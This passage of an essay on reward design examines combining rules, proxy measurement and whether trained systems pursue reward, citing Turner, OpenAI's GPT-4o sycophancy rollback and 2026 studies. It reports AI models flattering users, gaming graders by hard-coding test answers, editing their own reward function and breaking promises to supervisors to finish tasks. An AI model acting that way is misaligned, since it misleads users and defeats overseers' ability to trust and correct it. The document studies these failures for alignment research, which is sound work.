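The clinic prefers gentle jokes to insults because the insults break the limit. If each plan has an even chance of being replaced by music, the clinic prefers the insults, because that mixture stays within the limit and brings more smiling. This violates independence, so no reward function can rank the plans as the clinic does. A designer therefore cannot rewrite every rule as a sum.

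Eckersley's partial orders also violate completeness. Combining several people's preferences can violate transitivity. Suppose Ann prefers jokes, then songs, then stories; Ben prefers songs, then stories, then jokes; and Cal prefers stories, then jokes, then songs. Two of the three prefer jokes to songs, two prefer songs to stories, and two prefer stories to jokes. No single reward can fit this cycle, just as none could fit the cycle of four worlds. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) adds that the conflict is hidden when a reward model can't distinguish the options and becomes visible when the model describes them in more detail. Better measurement can therefore reveal the combining problem without solving it.

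Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat the rule for combining rewards as a commitment separate from the rewards themselves. They compare rewards without a combining rule to logical statements without words such as "and" or "or". For instance, the rewards 2, −1, 0 and 4 have a lower total than 1, 2, 2 and 2, but a higher peak. Somebody still has to decide which series is better, even if that decision is then written into the reward formula.

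### A better camera with the same formula

Another objection is that the proxy is the real cause. If smiles are a poor stand-in for happiness, perhaps the designer should measure happiness properly instead of adjusting the formula.

We can test this by changing the measurement and the rule separately. Suppose an optimiser is responsible for four people and has four options:

- **Help.** All four have a happiness of 6 and smile at 6.
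- **Paralyse.** All four have faces fixed in a smile of 10, but their happiness is −5.
- **Multiply.** The optimiser diverts resources from the four to create 1,000 more people, and all 1,004 have a happiness of 1 and smile at 1.
- **Manufacture.** The four die, and the optimiser makes a million mannequins that smile at 1 but feel nothing.

The rule is a total over either a fixed roster of the original four, with the dead at zero, or everyone and everything that registers a score. The table shows the best option in each case, with its score:

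| Measurement | Total for the original four | Total for whoever or whatever registers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect measure of happiness | Help (24) | Multiply (1,004) |
| Camera that detects smiles | Paralyse (40) | Manufacture (1,000,000) |

Paralysed faces and mannequins appear only in the bottom row, because a perfect measure would score them zero. A face painted on a wall belongs there too. The crowd of slightly happy people would still score above zero, because they really are slightly happy.

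Even with perfect measurement, the combining rule can also reward removing people. Suppose a fifth option lets three people die so that the fourth can reach a happiness of 9. If the rule averages happiness over whoever is alive, that option beats helping all four, 9 to 6. Altering people until they are easy to satisfy would also still score well, since their satisfaction would be real. If the rule counts separate spells of happiness, interrupting them still raises the score.

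Neither fault is the sole cause of the mannequins, because they appear only when both faults are present. Fixing only the camera leads to the crowd, and fixing only the roster leads to four paralysed people. In this example, a designer who could make only one repair should choose the camera, because the four would then have a happiness of 1 instead of −5. That choice depends on the numbers, though. If creating the crowd used up everything the four needed to live, fixing only the camera would leave them dead.

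The whole score, including its combining rule, could be called a proxy for what the designer wanted, which would make every failure a proxy failure. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* describes the problem in similarly general terms, and suggests that standard improvements in how a system explores and assigns credit for its rewards may not solve it. The broad definition is harmless, but a designer still has to know whether to replace the camera or the combining rule.

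Cheng and colleagues' mathematics models had two faults, only one of which came from the combining rule. Replacing the sum with a minimum prevented the early collapse, but stopping the models from exploiting the grader required checking some final answers.

### A thumbs-up and its weight

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

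OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and gives each a weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that its changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

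Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings have 20% of the weight, the frank answer wins 0.74 to 0.50. At 60%, the flattering answer wins 0.70 to 0.62. The ratings are equally accurate in both cases, and only the weights have changed.

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, which is a choice of time window. The company's two accounts therefore point to what it measured, how it weighted the measurements and when it took them.

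The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and its measures in such tests include thumbs-up ratings. The results were good, and the company released the update although some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Its release process had no test specifically for sycophancy.

This case partly supports the proxy objection, because approval is a poor stand-in for being helped. It also shows that a tolerable proxy can become harmful when it gets more weight. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that other changes, involving memory and fresher data, may have contributed. OpenAI didn't separate the effects of the different changes.

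### Does a trained system pursue its formula?

The best policy under a formula is what an optimiser of that formula would follow, but a trained system might not be such an optimiser. In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner asked his colleagues to imagine someone who watches an agent through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever it makes them smile. Training continues until the agent is generally intelligent. Turner thought something would probably go wrong, but he also thought the familiar prediction that the agent would paralyse the person's face assumed far too much about what the agent would come to want.

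His reasons are in Turner (2022), *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward strengthens whatever computations in the agent led to it. If the agent tells a joke because a person is nearby and then receives a reward, it becomes more likely to tell jokes when people are nearby. This can happen even if the agent wasn't thinking about reward, or even about smiles. Many such lessons could leave it with habits and interests that fit different situations, instead of one overriding goal.

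Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in a maze, an agent that seeks red objects does as well in training as one that seeks reward. Evolution similarly selected for passing on genes but produced people who care about friends and food.

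Mathematical proofs that an agent will find the best policy don't settle the matter either, because they typically require it to try every action. Suppose the waiting-room robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of paralysing a face on each visit. Over a million training visits, the chance that it ever does so is about 0.1%. If it never does, the high score that the formula would give to paralysis doesn't affect what the robot learns.

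Turner concluded that researchers should stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximise and study how training shapes an agent's thinking. But the combining rule is part of that training. If the robot happens to insult a smiling visitor, a count rewards it for getting the next smile sooner, while a total penalises it for cutting the current one short. Training with the two rules therefore reinforces different habits, even if the robot never represents either formula. Turner's argument is much stronger against predictions about options that training did not include, such as filling a galaxy with faces.

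Other researchers challenged his account of the smile example. Some argued that training tends to produce compact solutions, and that a general ability to plan, combined with a simple goal, is more compact than a long list of habits. One supporter of this view expected it to hold only when training covers a huge variety of tasks, and knew of no direct evidence for the claim about compactness. Another reply was that the paralysed face was never a firm prediction and was meant to show that nobody knew how to rule out such outcomes.

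The type of system matters too. Turner limited his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, and accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward, would do so. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of learning methods. The case is clearest for a robot that simulates each plan and chooses the one with the highest predicted return, because it is designed to pursue the formula.

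Turner originally assumed that an agent would develop other interests before it learned what reward was. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about machines told to make people smile, before its reinforcement learning begins. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he admits this mistake and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a system that mainly tries to increase the reward signal itself. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials.

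He distinguishes this from specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into its code. One reply to the essay points out that the difference matters only in rare situations where a model can overwrite the reward directly. Specification gaming is harmful enough in the smile example, because a machine can paralyse people's faces to raise its score without altering the camera or the formula.

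### What models learn from cheating

Several studies link reinforcement learning to this kind of gaming. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling of DeepSeek-V3 with additional reinforcement learning, cheats substantially more often than V3 on identical tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most of the five recent models it tested cheated more as tasks became harder. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not end it. When models could remember earlier games, those that had started cheating tended to continue.

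Evidence is mixed on how far the habit of cheating spreads. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to cheat on one kind of problem also cheated on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. They cheated less often on harder problems from LeetCode, possibly because cheating was harder there too.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model in programming environments that rewarded cheating. They then gave it problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that it could pass only by cheating. On one set, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on another set of programming problems and on mostly unrelated written tasks. In one of the written tasks, the model writes a thank-you note and is scored by a count of phrases such as "grateful". The model often cheated on the written tasks before the training,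 so there was less room for an increase. Still, the results fit Turner's picture of habits tied to particular situations better than they fit a general pursuit of reward.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the program that scores its work, rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

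In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. These are the rates at which each copy broke its promise:

| Version of the model | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In programming tests where the grader and the user or developer preferred different styles, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, although the trend varied between tests. Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect in another model after it was trained to cheat. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

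These results show behaviour that depends on the model's beliefs about what earns reward, which a fixed set of habits wouldn't explain. They don't show that the model wants reward for its own sake, and they come from versions without safety training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, also warn against treating cheating and reward-seeking as the same thing. A model might always skip difficult tests without thinking about its grader, while a reward-seeker might behave well because it believes good behaviour scores best. Even with a perfect grader, the reward-seeker could behave badly when nobody is grading it.

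Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like a motive to score well. If that trend continues, the combining rule will matter in more situations. A robot that has only learned to tell jokes when people are nearby has no goal involving a galaxy of faces, but one that works out what its grader would reward could have such a goal. It could try to fill the galaxy with smiling faces if the reward is the total, yet stop at a single perfect smile if the reward is the peak.
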